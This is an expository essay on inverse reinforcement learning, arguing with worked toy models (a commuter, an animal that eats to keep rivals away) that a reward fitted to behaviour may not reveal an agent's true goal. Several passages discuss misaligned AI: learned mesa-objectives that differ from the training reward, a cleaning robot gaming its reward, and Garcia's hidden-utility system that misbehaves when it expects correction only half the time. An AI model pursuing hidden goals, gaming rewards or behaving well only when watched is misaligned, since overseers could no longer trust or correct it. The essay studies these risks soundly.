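# Hidden goals of autonomous agents: why a reward function inferred from behaviour may not reveal the true high-level goal

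## Behaviour, reward and goals

People, animals and some machines act as though they have goals, and an observer who watches one long enough can often find a rule that predicts what it will do next. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning, does this mathematically. It uses a record of an agent's behaviour to compute a reward function, a formula that scores situations or actions in a way that makes sense of the behaviour. It is less clear how much this formula reveals about the agent's high-level goal, the outcome that its more immediate aims serve. For example, a reward for food might predict every move of an animal that actually eats to keep rivals out of its space.

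### A commuter and two roads

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For example, a woman driving to work can take the motorway, which gets her there in one stage, or the coast road, which takes two. Her *environment* consists of the states she can be in (at home, on the motorway, halfway along the coast, at the office), the actions open to her in each, and the rules for how actions change her state. These rules can involve chance. Turning onto the motorway, for instance, sometimes leads into a jam. The environment alone does not define what is good or bad for her.

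The *reward function*, r(s, a), gives a number to action a in state s. Suppose the driver earns 0 for taking the motorway, 1 for each stage of the coast road because of the view, and 10 for arriving at the office. Her *policy* is the rule that specifies what she does in each state. The whole policy describes her behaviour exactly but does not explain why she behaves that way.

Two more terms connect the reward to the behaviour. The *discount factor*, β, is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much later rewards count: a reward one stage off counts β times its face value, a reward two stages off β² times. The *value* of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from it, with later rewards discounted in this way. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices,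 write the value of state s under policy π as an expected sum, which comes to this when written out:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

The best policy takes, in every state, the action with the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. With β = 0.9, the motorway is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the commuter and the coast road 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 10, so she takes the coast road. If she is less patient, with β = 0.5, the same rewards give 5 for the motorway and 4 for the coast road, so she takes the motorway.

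We have also assumed that the commuter does the sums correctly. An agent's *planner* is the procedure, good or bad, that turns a reward function into behaviour, and a real commuter's planner may rely largely on habit.

### Running the calculation backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the problem of reinforcement learning, which is to find good behaviour for a given reward function. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the inverse problem in 1998. In his version, the task is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body.

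Andrew Ng and Russell followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which gave the first methods for solving the problem. They had two motives. One was scientific. If reinforcement learning is a fair model of how animals and people learn, researchers still have to work out what the reward is, because they cannot observe it directly. The other motive was engineering. For many tasks, an expert can demonstrate good performance but cannot write down a formula for it. Driving is the standard example, since a driver trades off speed, distance from the car ahead and lane changes without assigning weights to them.

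An engineer could copy the driver's policy directly. Ng and Russell preferred the reward function because it is often a much shorter description of the behaviour and transfers better to new situations. A copied policy is a list of responses to situations, so it can fail when the situations change a little. A machine with a reward function can use it to plan in the new situation. This advantage holds only if the function is correct beyond the demonstrations, and most of the later difficulties come from this requirement.

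Researchers have since used IRL for both purposes. *What do animals want?* (2018), a report on work at Kyoto University, describes an attempt to infer what worms find rewarding from their behaviour. In engineering, Rawat and Rust describe what they believe to be the largest published application, in which a team used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a reward function for routes. The function had 360 million parameters and represented how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

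Google Maps can recommend good routes even if the rewards it infers are not the travellers' real reasons. If drivers avoid a steep road, the recommendation is equally good whether they are saving fuel or are afraid of the bends. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used the same principle in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treated the reward as a weighted sum of known features. A learner that matches the expert's discounted total for each feature does as well as the expert, even though the match does not determine the weights. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) say that whether the inferred preferences are the true ones matters little for imitation but is crucial for understanding what an agent is after.

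Researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, belong to the second group. They became interested because rewards are hard to write by hand. In a textbook case, a cleaning robot that earns a point for each bit of dirt it picks up does best by tipping the dirt out and picking it up again. Learning the reward from people seemed to avoid this problem. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. The human's reward function determines the reward for both, but the robot does not know that function at the start. The human can teach and the robot can learn actively, so the two are better placed than an observer who only watches. But the game requires a human who knows the reward function. As Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) write in *An Efficient,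 Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, "only the human knows the parameters of the reward function".

### Three meanings of "goal"

Whether IRL finds an agent's goal depends on what "goal" means, and even researchers in the field use the word loosely. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points to two uses of the word in reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook, propose in their "reward hypothesis" that all that people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. But the same researchers also call grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator a goal.

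Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) wanted to know what a trained AI system might end up pursuing. Their paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, makes a more useful division, between three things.

Hubinger and colleagues call the reward function that fits an agent's behaviour the *behavioural objective*, and define it as whatever "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover. Almost anything has one. A bottle cap behaves exactly as if it were maximising a function that equals 1 when it does what a bottle cap does and 0 otherwise. This function fits perfectly but is useless, because it only restates the behaviour.

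Some systems represent an aim internally, as the criterion in a search. They generate possible actions or plans, score them by that criterion and act on the best. In a trained system, Hubinger and colleagues call the criterion the mesa-objective. Whether a system has one depends on the algorithm it runs, so its inputs and outputs alone are not enough to tell. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017), on simulated creatures that evolved in a computer, uses a different theory to argue something similar. It says that the creatures' apparent intention comes from the observer, and that nobody can infer agency from behaviour that looks goal-directed.

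An agent's goal can mean the outcome for which evolution selected it or an engineer built it. A bottle cap has a purpose in this sense, because a designer searched for something that would keep water in a bottle, although the cap itself pursues nothing. In machine learning, this kind of goal is called the base objective, the score the training process uses to choose among possible systems. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution as an illustration, though they say the comparison will not stand close scrutiny. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for spreading their genes, but some humans decide to have no children.

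An agent's goal can differ from the reward it was trained on, even when its behaviour in training fits both. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, in training mazes where every door is red. The system may learn the goal of reaching doors, or it may learn the goal of reaching red things, though the reward is for reaching doors. An observer would find that "reward for doors" and "reward for red things" both fit the training runs. To tell them apart, the observer would need to see the system in a maze with blue doors and a red object that is not a door.

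The high-level goal is an aim represented inside the agent, but an agent can represent several aims, some of which serve others. A commuter, for example, wants to reach the motorway junction because she wants to reach the office, and she wants to reach the office for some further reason. A reward function fitted to her behaviour might capture the aim at any of these levels.

### The argument

The case for doubt about inferred rewards has four premises and a conclusion.

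1. An observer sees an agent's behaviour in a limited range of situations.
2. Behaviour is the joint product of the agent's goal, its beliefs, its planner and its environment.
3. Within the range that the observer sees, different high-level goals can produce the same behaviour.
4. The agent's own report need not settle which goal it has.

Therefore, a reward function that fits the behaviour may not state the agent's high-level goal.

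Theorists often assume that the observer knows the agent's entire policy, meaning what it would do in every state of the environment. The limit in premise 1 still applies, because that policy covers only one environment. Even a complete record from the red-door mazes would contain no blue doors.

As an example for premise 2, suppose an observer sees only that the commuter takes the motorway every day. She may enjoy the sea view but be impatient, as in the calculation with β = 0.5. She may be patient and not care about the view, since with β = 0.9 and no reward for scenery, the motorway is worth 9 and the coast road 8.1. She may be patient and love the view, but wrongly believe that a landslide has closed the coast road. Or she may intend to try the coast road one day but keep taking the motorway out of habit. Rawat and Rust describe the general problem as inverting a function that takes a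 discount factor, rewards and beliefs as inputs and returns a policy. Without further restrictions, the policy does not determine a unique set of inputs.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward by fixing some of the inputs in advance. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), they generally take information about the environment as given, and none tries to infer the agent's whole mental state from its policy. They also need what Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model, an assumption about how the agent's policy depends on its reward. The usual models treat the agent as optimal apart from some noise. People differ from these models in ways that experiments can measure, so an error in the model can cause an error in the inferred reward.

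The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which would hold even if the observer knew the commuter's patience, beliefs and planning habits exactly. A reward of 10 for reaching the office fits her morning commute perfectly, but she may go for the salary, for the company of a particular colleague, or to get out of the house. In an ordinary week, she would drive the same route for any of these reasons. The premise requires only that such cases occur, and the maze and commuter examples establish that. The mathematical results on underdetermination (the condition in which even complete data are compatible with more than one answer) bear on the separate question of how common such cases are.

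Asking her would often help the observer a great deal, but according to premise 4 it is not always enough. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a proposal to learn reward functions from people's feedback, starts from the observation that a user has only an implicit understanding of what the task is for. This is fairly weak evidence for the premise, because people can fail to spell out what they want from a robot without being mistaken about their own motives. It does cast doubt on the cooperative game's assumption that the human knows the reward function.

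### "May not" and "can never"

The argument shows only that a reward function that fits the behaviour may not reveal the goal. The same argument is sometimes used to claim that behaviour can never reveal it, but this does not follow. Even if every limited set of observations is consistent with more than one goal, there need not be a particular pair of goals that no possible observation could distinguish. For example, an agent's response to a blue door can distinguish a love of doors from a love of red things. Similarly, if the commuter applies for a transfer in the same week that her colleague moves to another branch, her salary looks like a poorer explanation than it did before.

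Some formal results also support inferring rewards from behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that, under the proof's assumptions, an observer can recover an agent's reward function up to a constant by seeing it act in two environments with sufficiently different rules. Outside knowledge can also help. Economists who studied professional tennis players could infer servers' beliefs about where to aim because they could reasonably assume that the servers wanted to win the game. Leike and colleagues base their research programme on the intuition that most humans can learn what others intend easily enough.

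Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic and think it will never be realistic to remove all ambiguity and modelling error from IRL, except possibly in very narrow domains. But some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. If the commuter's rewards were all twice as large, she would make the same choices in every environment, and we would not say she had a different goal. The ambiguity matters if the reward functions that still fit the behaviour correspond to different ultimate goals, and researchers have to work that out case by case.

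## Food-seeking that serves to keep rivals away

Suppose an animal eats all the food it finds. Leftover food attracts a rival, which leaves when there is nothing to eat. The animal may eat because it likes food or because it wants the place to itself. A model with two states and two actions is enough to show that its behaviour can be exactly the same in both cases.

The rival is present in state C (crowded) and gone in state E (empty). At each step, the animal either eats or rests. Eating finishes the food, so the next state is always E. Resting leaves food on the ground, so the next state is always C. The discount factor is 0.9.

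### Two reasons to eat

The first agent receives a reward of 1 for each meal and nothing else. If it always eats, its discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it rests once and then goes back to eating, it gets nothing now and the same 10 one step later, so its total is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The rival does not affect either total.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step it spends in E and nothing for eating. If it is alone and keeps eating, it stays alone and collects 10. If the rival is there, the agent has to wait a step for the rival to leave, so eating is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Resting in C delays this by another step, so it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Resting in E earns 1 immediately but brings the rival back, so it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1.

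| State | Action now, then always eating | Value to the food agent | Value to the space agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, rival present | Eat | 10 | 9 |
| C, rival present | Rest | 9 | 8.1 |
| E, rival gone | Eat | 10 | 10 |
| E, rival gone | Rest | 9 | 9.1 |

Both agents eat at every step, so an observer who knows what each would do in both states still cannot tell them apart. In practice the observer would know even less, because an animal that always eats meets the rival at most once, at the start. After that, the observer sees only an animal eating alone and might never learn that there was a rival to keep away.

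The animal could also want both things. Suppose a meal is worth f to it and a step alone is worth s. Eating now instead of resting gains f at once, plus one extra step alone next time, which is worth 0.9s today. Everything after that is the same. So in both states, eating beats resting by

f + 0.9s

and the animal always eats if this sum is above zero. Any mixture in which it likes food, space or both will pass. The behaviour therefore cannot show whether space is the animal's main goal, a minor one or no goal at all.

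The sum can also be positive when one of the terms is negative. For an animal that finds eating unpleasant (f = −0.5) but values being alone (s = 1), the sum is 0.4, so it eats at every step, much as people swallow medicine. For an animal that enjoys food (f = 1) but dislikes being alone (s = −1), the sum is 0.1. It also eats at every step, even though this drives away company it would prefer to keep.

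Occasional mistakes would not necessarily reveal the animal's goal either. Suppose it sometimes rests by accident, and does so more often when it loses less by resting. If a step spent alone is worth 1.11 to the space agent, it loses 0.9 × 1.11, or about 1, with each mistake, the same as the food agent. The two would then make mistakes equally often.

### Fencing the rival out

To tell the two agents apart, an experimenter has to break the link between eating and being alone. Suppose each meal takes effort, which reduces the reward by 0.1. This alone doesn't change either agent's behaviour, since eating still beats resting by 0.9 for the food agent and 0.8 for the space agent. Then the experimenter builds a fence that keeps the rival out for good, so the state is E whatever the animal does.

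Behind the fence, the food agent earns 0.9 per meal after the effort penalty, for a total of 9, and nothing if it rests, so it keeps eating. The space agent earns 1 per step whether or not it eats, minus the same penalty when it eats. It stops eating because it would total 10 by resting and 9 by eating. Without the penalty, the space agent would have no reason to prefer either action.

The fence test is less informative about mixed motives. Behind the fence, an animal eats whenever a meal is worth more to it than the effort, so one that values food at f = 0.2 and space at s = 1 eats just as the pure food agent does. The experimenter can learn more by raising the effort until the animal gives up. It gives up when the effort exceeds f + 0.9s without the fence and f with it, which for this animal are 1.1 and 0.2. Dividing the difference of 0.9 by the discount factor, also 0.9, gives a value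 for space of 1.

The calculation assumes that the experimenter knows the discount factor and that the animal understands what the fence does. A real animal would also need food to stay alive, so even a space agent would eat behind the fence. The experimenter would therefore have to check whether it ate less, not just whether it ate.

A similar result holds for social motives in general. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) studies how to infer from behaviour both an agent's own reward function and its level of altruism, meaning how much it cares about the rewards of others. The paper shows that watching an agent in a single group leaves its own reward ambiguous, even if the observer already knows how altruistic it is. Watching it in several groups can remove this ambiguity, and the conditions for this are the same whether or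 not the observer knows its level of altruism. Like the fence, a change of group alters what an action does for others while the agent's motives stay the same. The method assumes that the agent's rewards really divide into a part for itself and a part for others.

### A helper who brings more food

The difference between the two agents matters when someone acts on the inferred reward. Suppose a helper watches the animal eat, concludes that it wants food, and supplies more than it can finish. There are then always leftovers, so the rival never goes away. If eating takes no effort, the food agent eats at every step and collects 10, as before. The space agent is stuck in C and collects 0, when it would have collected 9 or 10 without help.

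The helper may not notice the mistake. Eating no longer drives the rival off, so the space agent stops eating if meals take any effort. A helper who is sure that the animal wants food could think that it is full or ill, or that it wants a different kind of food, all of which are consistent with the inferred goal.

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) proposes a helper that tries to increase another agent's choices without guessing its goal. In the simplest version, the helper counts how many different states the other agent could reach within a fixed number of steps, and acts to make that number as large as possible. The reasoning is that having more options is useful for most goals.

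In one test by Franzmeyer and colleagues, an agent on a grid wants an apple on the far side of a door that stays open only while a helper stands on a switch. The helper gets no reward for the apple and has no information about the other agent's reward. The researchers report that, across three kinds of environment, such helpers did about as well as helpers trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. They also found cases in which giving the other agent the most choice led to worse results.

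In the food world, the animal can reach two states, C and E, without intervention. With surplus food it can reach only C, so a helper that counts reachable states would not make the mistake of overfeeding it. But with the fence it can reach only E, so the same helper would not build the fence either, and would miss an opportunity. If each meal reduces reward by 0.1, the fence raises the space agent's total reward from 9 to 10, even if the rival was already gone, and does not harm the food agent. The helper doesn't need to know what the animal wants, but by counting states it also treats a rival's presence as an option worth preserving.

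### Artificial agents with a similar structure

An agent may also eat for a goal other than food or space. Some researchers have built simulated agents that look for food without being rewarded for it. These agents follow the *maximum occupancy principle*, which means they try to keep as wide a range of future actions and states open as they can. "Occupancy" here refers to possible futures, not territory. Food matters only because an agent that runs out of energy has no future actions to choose from.

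In one experiment in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), such an agent lives on a grid with a small food source in one corner and a predator that is drawn towards the agent and kills it if it gets there. The agent develops strategies for hiding and escaping that an observer would take for hunger and fear. An inferred reward for food and penalty for being caught might predict much of its behaviour, although its designers gave it neither.

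A richer environment can still expose the difference. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) compares occupancy agents with active inference agents, which have built-in preferences about what should happen to them. When food sources were uncertain, the occupancy agents switched between looking for food and exploring other sources, depending on their energy and their beliefs about the food, while the active inference agents mostly stayed near a single source. An observer who recorded only that both kinds of agent went to food would miss this difference.

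Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes an AI system whose structure is even closer to that of the animal that eats to be alone. Part of the system's utility function (its reward function) is hidden from it. It can ask for the score of a situation it is considering, but it cannot look at the formula that produces the score. It also loses points for learning anything about the hidden part:

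total score = hidden score − penalty for what it knows about the hidden score

If the system does something its designers dislike, they step in and explain what it did wrong. The explanation gives the system information about the hidden part, which triggers the penalty, so the system does better by working out what the designers want and doing that. It seeks their approval to keep information away, as the animal eats to keep a rival away, but an observer would see only that it seeks approval.

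Garcia argues that this works for any hidden function, even one unrelated to what the designers want. If so, good behaviour would tell an observer almost nothing about the hidden function. But the argument depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of being corrected. Suppose an approved action has a hidden score of 2, a disapproved one has a hidden score of 5, and the penalty is 4. If correction is certain, the disapproved action is worth 5 − 4 = 1, so the system behaves. If the system expects to be corrected only half the time, the same action is worth an average of 3, so it misbehaves. Garcia answers that designers can always make the penalty large enough, unless the system is completely certain of deceiving them. The paper contains no experiment, and Garcia writes that the idea probably could not be tested yet, because no system was good enough at modelling what other minds intend.

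### Territories larger than an animal needs

Territorial defence in animals may resemble the example. In 1977 the biologist J. Verner suggested that animals might gain more from defending a territory than the resources in it. According to the summary in *Territoriality in Tree Swallows* (Harris, 1985), animals first evolved territorial behaviour for direct benefits such as food, nest sites and cover. Once they had it, they could also use it to stop others of their species from breeding, which would increase their own share of the next generation. They might then hold "superterritories", larger than they need. The hypothesis is about what evolution favours, which need not match anything the animal wants.

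By Harris's account, Rothstein and several others replied in 1979 that this behaviour could hardly spread unless it did not reduce the animal's own fitness and the population was very small. This is because an animal that shuts out a rival also reduces competition for its neighbours, including those that have deprived nobody and so have lost no fitness by doing it.

Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, compare the reduced competition to a public good and put the point into a formula. Let c be what the behaviour costs the animal, and b the total benefit that the reduced competition brings to a well-mixed population of N individuals. The animal gets back only its own share, so selection favours the behaviour if

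b/N > c

If the total benefit is 1 and the cost is 0.05, for example, the behaviour pays only in populations of fewer than 20.

Parker and Knowlton had already worked out a fuller model in 1980. Each extra unit of territory reduces an animal's number of offspring at a rate a, but those offspring then face less competition for territories of their own. The equilibrium territory size under selection is 1/(aN), where N is the population size. With a = 0.05, this is 2 units in a population of 10 and 0.2 units in a population of 100. The model therefore supports both Verner and his critics, because evolution can favour taking territory to deprive others, but the effect shrinks quickly as the population grows. The effect can persist in a large population if a is tiny. A population of 1,000 with a = 0.001 gives 1 unit, the same as a population of 20 with a = 0.05.

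Researchers who agreed on this result disagreed about the purpose of the behaviour. Several had described superterritories as spite, meaning that the animal harms itself to harm others. Patel and colleagues reanalysed the model and found the same territory size, 1/(aN), but concluded that the behaviour is selfish.

The two methods predict the same evolution but differ in how they count the benefit of reduced competition. In a fully mixed population of 10 with a = 0.05, an extra unit of territory at the resting point lowers the animal's number of surviving offspring by about 0.056, while the reduced competition among offspring raises it by the same amount. If we credit this benefit to the animal, extra territory has no net effect at the resting point and a net benefit at every smaller size, which makes the behaviour selfish. If we count the benefit as part of an effect on the whole population,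 the animal seems to give up 0.056 offspring to hurt its rivals, which looks like spite.

Patel and colleagues have good reason to prefer their definition, because it counts all of the behaviour's effects on the animal's own reproduction. They also show that true spite can evolve only if animals aim the harm at individuals less closely related to them than the bystanders who benefit. But Krupp, whom they cite, proposes classifying such behaviour by its immediate effects alone, which would still make superterritories spiteful.

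Field evidence is more limited. In 1979, Harris reported that tree swallows defended an extra nest box they did not need for successful breeding. He saw little or no disadvantage to them in this, and suggested that the behaviour fitted Verner's hypothesis. Robertson and Gibbs disagreed in 1982. They called the superterritories an artefact of the experiment, and argued that swallows move between populations so much that the population that matters for evolution is very large. In their own study, territory size did not depend on how many nest boxes a swallow could easily defend, and the birds did not put more effort into defending the side with the extra box.

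Harris answered that their sample was too small for the lack of a difference to be strong evidence. He also argued that a large population is not an obstacle if keeping others out does no harm to the defender. Selection usually outweighs chance when 4Ns is greater than 1, where N is the effective population size and s is the advantage of the trait. For a new trait of this kind, s is about 1/N, so 4Ns is about 4 however large the population is. This fits the later formula, in which very low harm to the defender can make up for a large N, but the case then depends on a level of harm that Harris had judged from observation. He called for studies of how much the behaviour harms the defender, whether it is inherited and how it affects breeding. Even if the harm is close to zero, a swallow might guard a second box in case it loses the first, and an observer would see the same defence.

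Patel and colleagues suggest that fig wasps are a better place to look for such extreme competition. Males fight over females inside a single fig, and they fight much more intensely as the number of males falls. The model predicts this because, with fewer males, each one gets a larger share of the benefit from removing a rival.

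## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

An observer who knows an agent's whole policy, its discount factor and every rule of its environment still cannot work out its reward function. In the food world, an animal that likes food and an animal that wants space both eat at every step, and infinitely many other reward functions would lead to the same behaviour. Researchers have worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. Some differ only in their units, while others describe different goals.

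### Rewards that fit any behaviour

The simplest reward function that fits any behaviour gives a reward of 0 for everything. An agent with this reward function collects 0 whatever it does, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Any other constant reward has the same effect. If every step earns 3 and the discount factor is 0.9, every policy earns a discounted total of 30.

Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no experiment can rule out the zero reward, because it fits every policy in every environment. They also explain why an observer may as well ignore it. An agent with no preferences can behave in any way, including exactly like an agent that loves food, so a method that always recognised the indifferent agent would misjudge the food lover.

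Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, as with the commuter whose rewards were all doubled. Adding a constant k to every reward doesn't change it either, because every total rises by the same amount, k/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor (β in the commuter example). Amin and Singh give the example of four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns these into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which they compare to a change of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars.

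Subtracting the same amount from every reward can seem to change the agent's motive. The food agent earns 1 for eating and 0 for resting. If we subtract 1 from both, it earns 0 for eating and −1 for resting, so it seems to hate resting. Both versions behave the same as long as the agent cannot stop collecting rewards. If it could leave for good and earn 0 from then on, the first version would stay to earn its total of 10, but the second would have no reason to prefer staying.

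### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions that fit a given policy. Their condition is for rewards that depend only on the state. The policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P_a is a table of the probabilities that action a leads from each current state (row) to each next state (column). P_π is the same kind of table for the policy, so each row gives the probabilities for the agent's usual action in that state. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

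The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals the infinite sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …. Each entry is the expected number of times the agent visits one state from a given starting state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these numbers by the rewards gives V, the value of each state under the policy.

The condition therefore compares P_πV, the average value of the next state if the agent takes its usual action, with P_aV, the average value if it takes action a. The policy is optimal if the first is at least as large as the second from every state. The reward for the current state cancels out because the agent collects it either way. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this cancellation to derive the condition.

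In the food world, an animal that starts in C and always eats spends one step in C and then a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 steps in E. If it starts in E, it spends a discounted 10 steps there. So V(C) = R(C) + 9R(E) and V(E) = 10R(E). Eating leads to E and resting leads to C, so the condition is V(E) ≥ V(C), which simplifies to

R(E) ≥ R(C)

According to this result, any animal that always eats likes being alone at least as much as company. The food agent always eats, but it doesn't care about company. Its reward depends on its actions, not its state, so an observer who considers only state rewards cannot express it. That observer can infer only a constant reward or a reward for space.

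### All the rewards that make an animal eat

To include the food agent, we need a separate reward for each action in each state. Let a and b be the rewards for eating and resting in C, and c and d the rewards for eating and resting in E. An animal that always eats collects c at every step once it is in E, so V(E) = 10c. If it starts in C, it first collects a and then moves to E, so V(C) = a + 0.9 × 10c = a + 9c.

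If the animal rests once in C and then goes back to eating, it gets b + 0.9(a + 9c). Eating is at least as good when a + 9c is no smaller than this, which simplifies to

b ≤ 0.1a + 0.9c

If it rests once in E, it gets d + 0.9(a + 9c). Eating is at least as good when 10c is no smaller than this, which simplifies to

d ≤ 1.9c − 0.9a

"Always eat" is optimal exactly when both conditions hold. The food reward has a = c = 1 and b = d = 0, so the conditions are 0 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ 1. The space reward has a = b = 0 and c = d = 1, so the conditions are 0 ≤ 0.9 and 1 ≤ 1.9. Both rewards satisfy both conditions, as does the zero reward.

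We can also estimate what share of reward functions the behaviour rules out. Suppose an observer knows nothing about the four rewards and treats each as an independent draw from a bell curve centred on zero. "Always eat" is then optimal for about 34 per cent of the possible reward functions, so learning the whole policy rules out about two thirds of them and leaves infinitely many.

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method needs a further rule to choose among these reward functions. Amin and Singh describe one, suggested by Ng and Russell, that favours rewards for which the observed action beats the alternatives by a wide margin, and penalises large rewards. In the food world, the two margins add up to 2.8c − 0.8a − b − d. If the rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is 2 per unit of reward, only c is worth changing from zero. The rule then picks a reward of 1 for eating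 and 0 for everything else. This fits the behaviour perfectly, but neither the food agent nor the space agent has this motive.

### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward function are much larger than a change of units but still never affect what the agent should do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied them for a practical reason. Engineers often give a learning system extra rewards for making progress, and the system may then collect the extra rewards instead of doing its job. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of this sort to rewards that lacked a particular form:

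R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s' is the next state, and Φ is any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. *Potential shaping* adds the discounted potential of the next state to the agent's reward and subtracts the potential of the current state.

To see why it changes no choice, we can add up the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting as usual:

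[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent is already in s₀ when it chooses, so the total discounted reward of every course of action changes by the same amount, and the best one stays the best. The calculation does not depend on the environment's rules, so it holds in every environment with the same discount factor.

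For example, a shaping term would remove the cleaning robot's reason to tip out its dirt and collect it again. If the potential is the amount of dirt in the bin, the robot loses reward when it tips the dirt out, so it gains nothing overall by collecting it again. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any change other than adding such a term or rescaling the reward can alter the best policy, unless one assumes more about the environment.

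Shaping can remove the apparent goal from a reward function. The patient commuter (γ = 0.9), for example, earns 1 for each coast stage and 10 for arriving. Her value is 10 at home, at the halfway point and at the office. Suppose we use these values as potentials, with a potential of 0 once the journey is over. Each coast stage is now worth 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, arriving is worth 10 − 10 = 0, and the motorway is worth 0 + 9 − 10 = −1. She still takes the coast road, but the new function only penalises the motorway and contains no reward for getting to the office.

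Amin and Singh would treat two reward functions that agree in every environment as one set of incentives written in two ways. That is reasonable for predicting what an agent does, but it does not identify the high-level goal, since two agents could represent different aims while acting alike. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows how the difference could arise during learning. A learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with different estimates of how good each action is. Under a broad class of policies, nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. A commuter may therefore seem to get a reward for reaching the motorway junction when she only started with high expectations of it.

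### From food to space by shaping

Food and space are connected in the same way. Take the food reward, multiply it by 0.9, and add shaping with a potential of 0 for C and −1 for E:

| Move | 0.9 × food reward | Shaping term | Sum | Space reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat in C, go to E | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Rest in C, stay in C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eat in E, stay in E | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rest in E, go to C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

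The sum equals the space reward for every move that can happen in the food world. So the two agents agree on how to rank all possible policies, not only on which is best.

The food agent and the space agent behave differently in the fence test, even though shaping and rescaling never change the best policy in any environment. This happens because the fence makes a fifth move possible, resting in E and staying there. The shaped food reward matches the space reward on the four moves that are possible without the fence, but on the fifth move it is 0 + 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1, while the space reward is 1.

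### Agents that sometimes choose the worse action

An agent that always takes the best action shows which action it prefers but not by how much. An agent that makes mistakes can show more, because it will usually make costly mistakes less often. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents of this kind. These agents maximise their reward plus a bonus for randomness, and a number λ fixes the size of the bonus. In state s, such an agent takes action a with probability

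π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a now and acting as usual afterwards. When λ is close to zero, the agent nearly always picks the best action. As λ grows, its choices become more even. If λ = 1, for example, the food agent gains 1 by eating instead of resting, so it is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to eat, which means that it eats 73 per cent of the time.

The observer can count how often the agent takes each action and run the formula backwards. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so taking logarithms and rearranging gives

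r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

where E[v(s')] is the average value of the next state. The observer can measure the first term on the right but not v, the agent's value function. Cao and colleagues proved that v can be any function at all. For each choice of v, there is exactly one reward function that produces the observed behaviour and has v as its value function.

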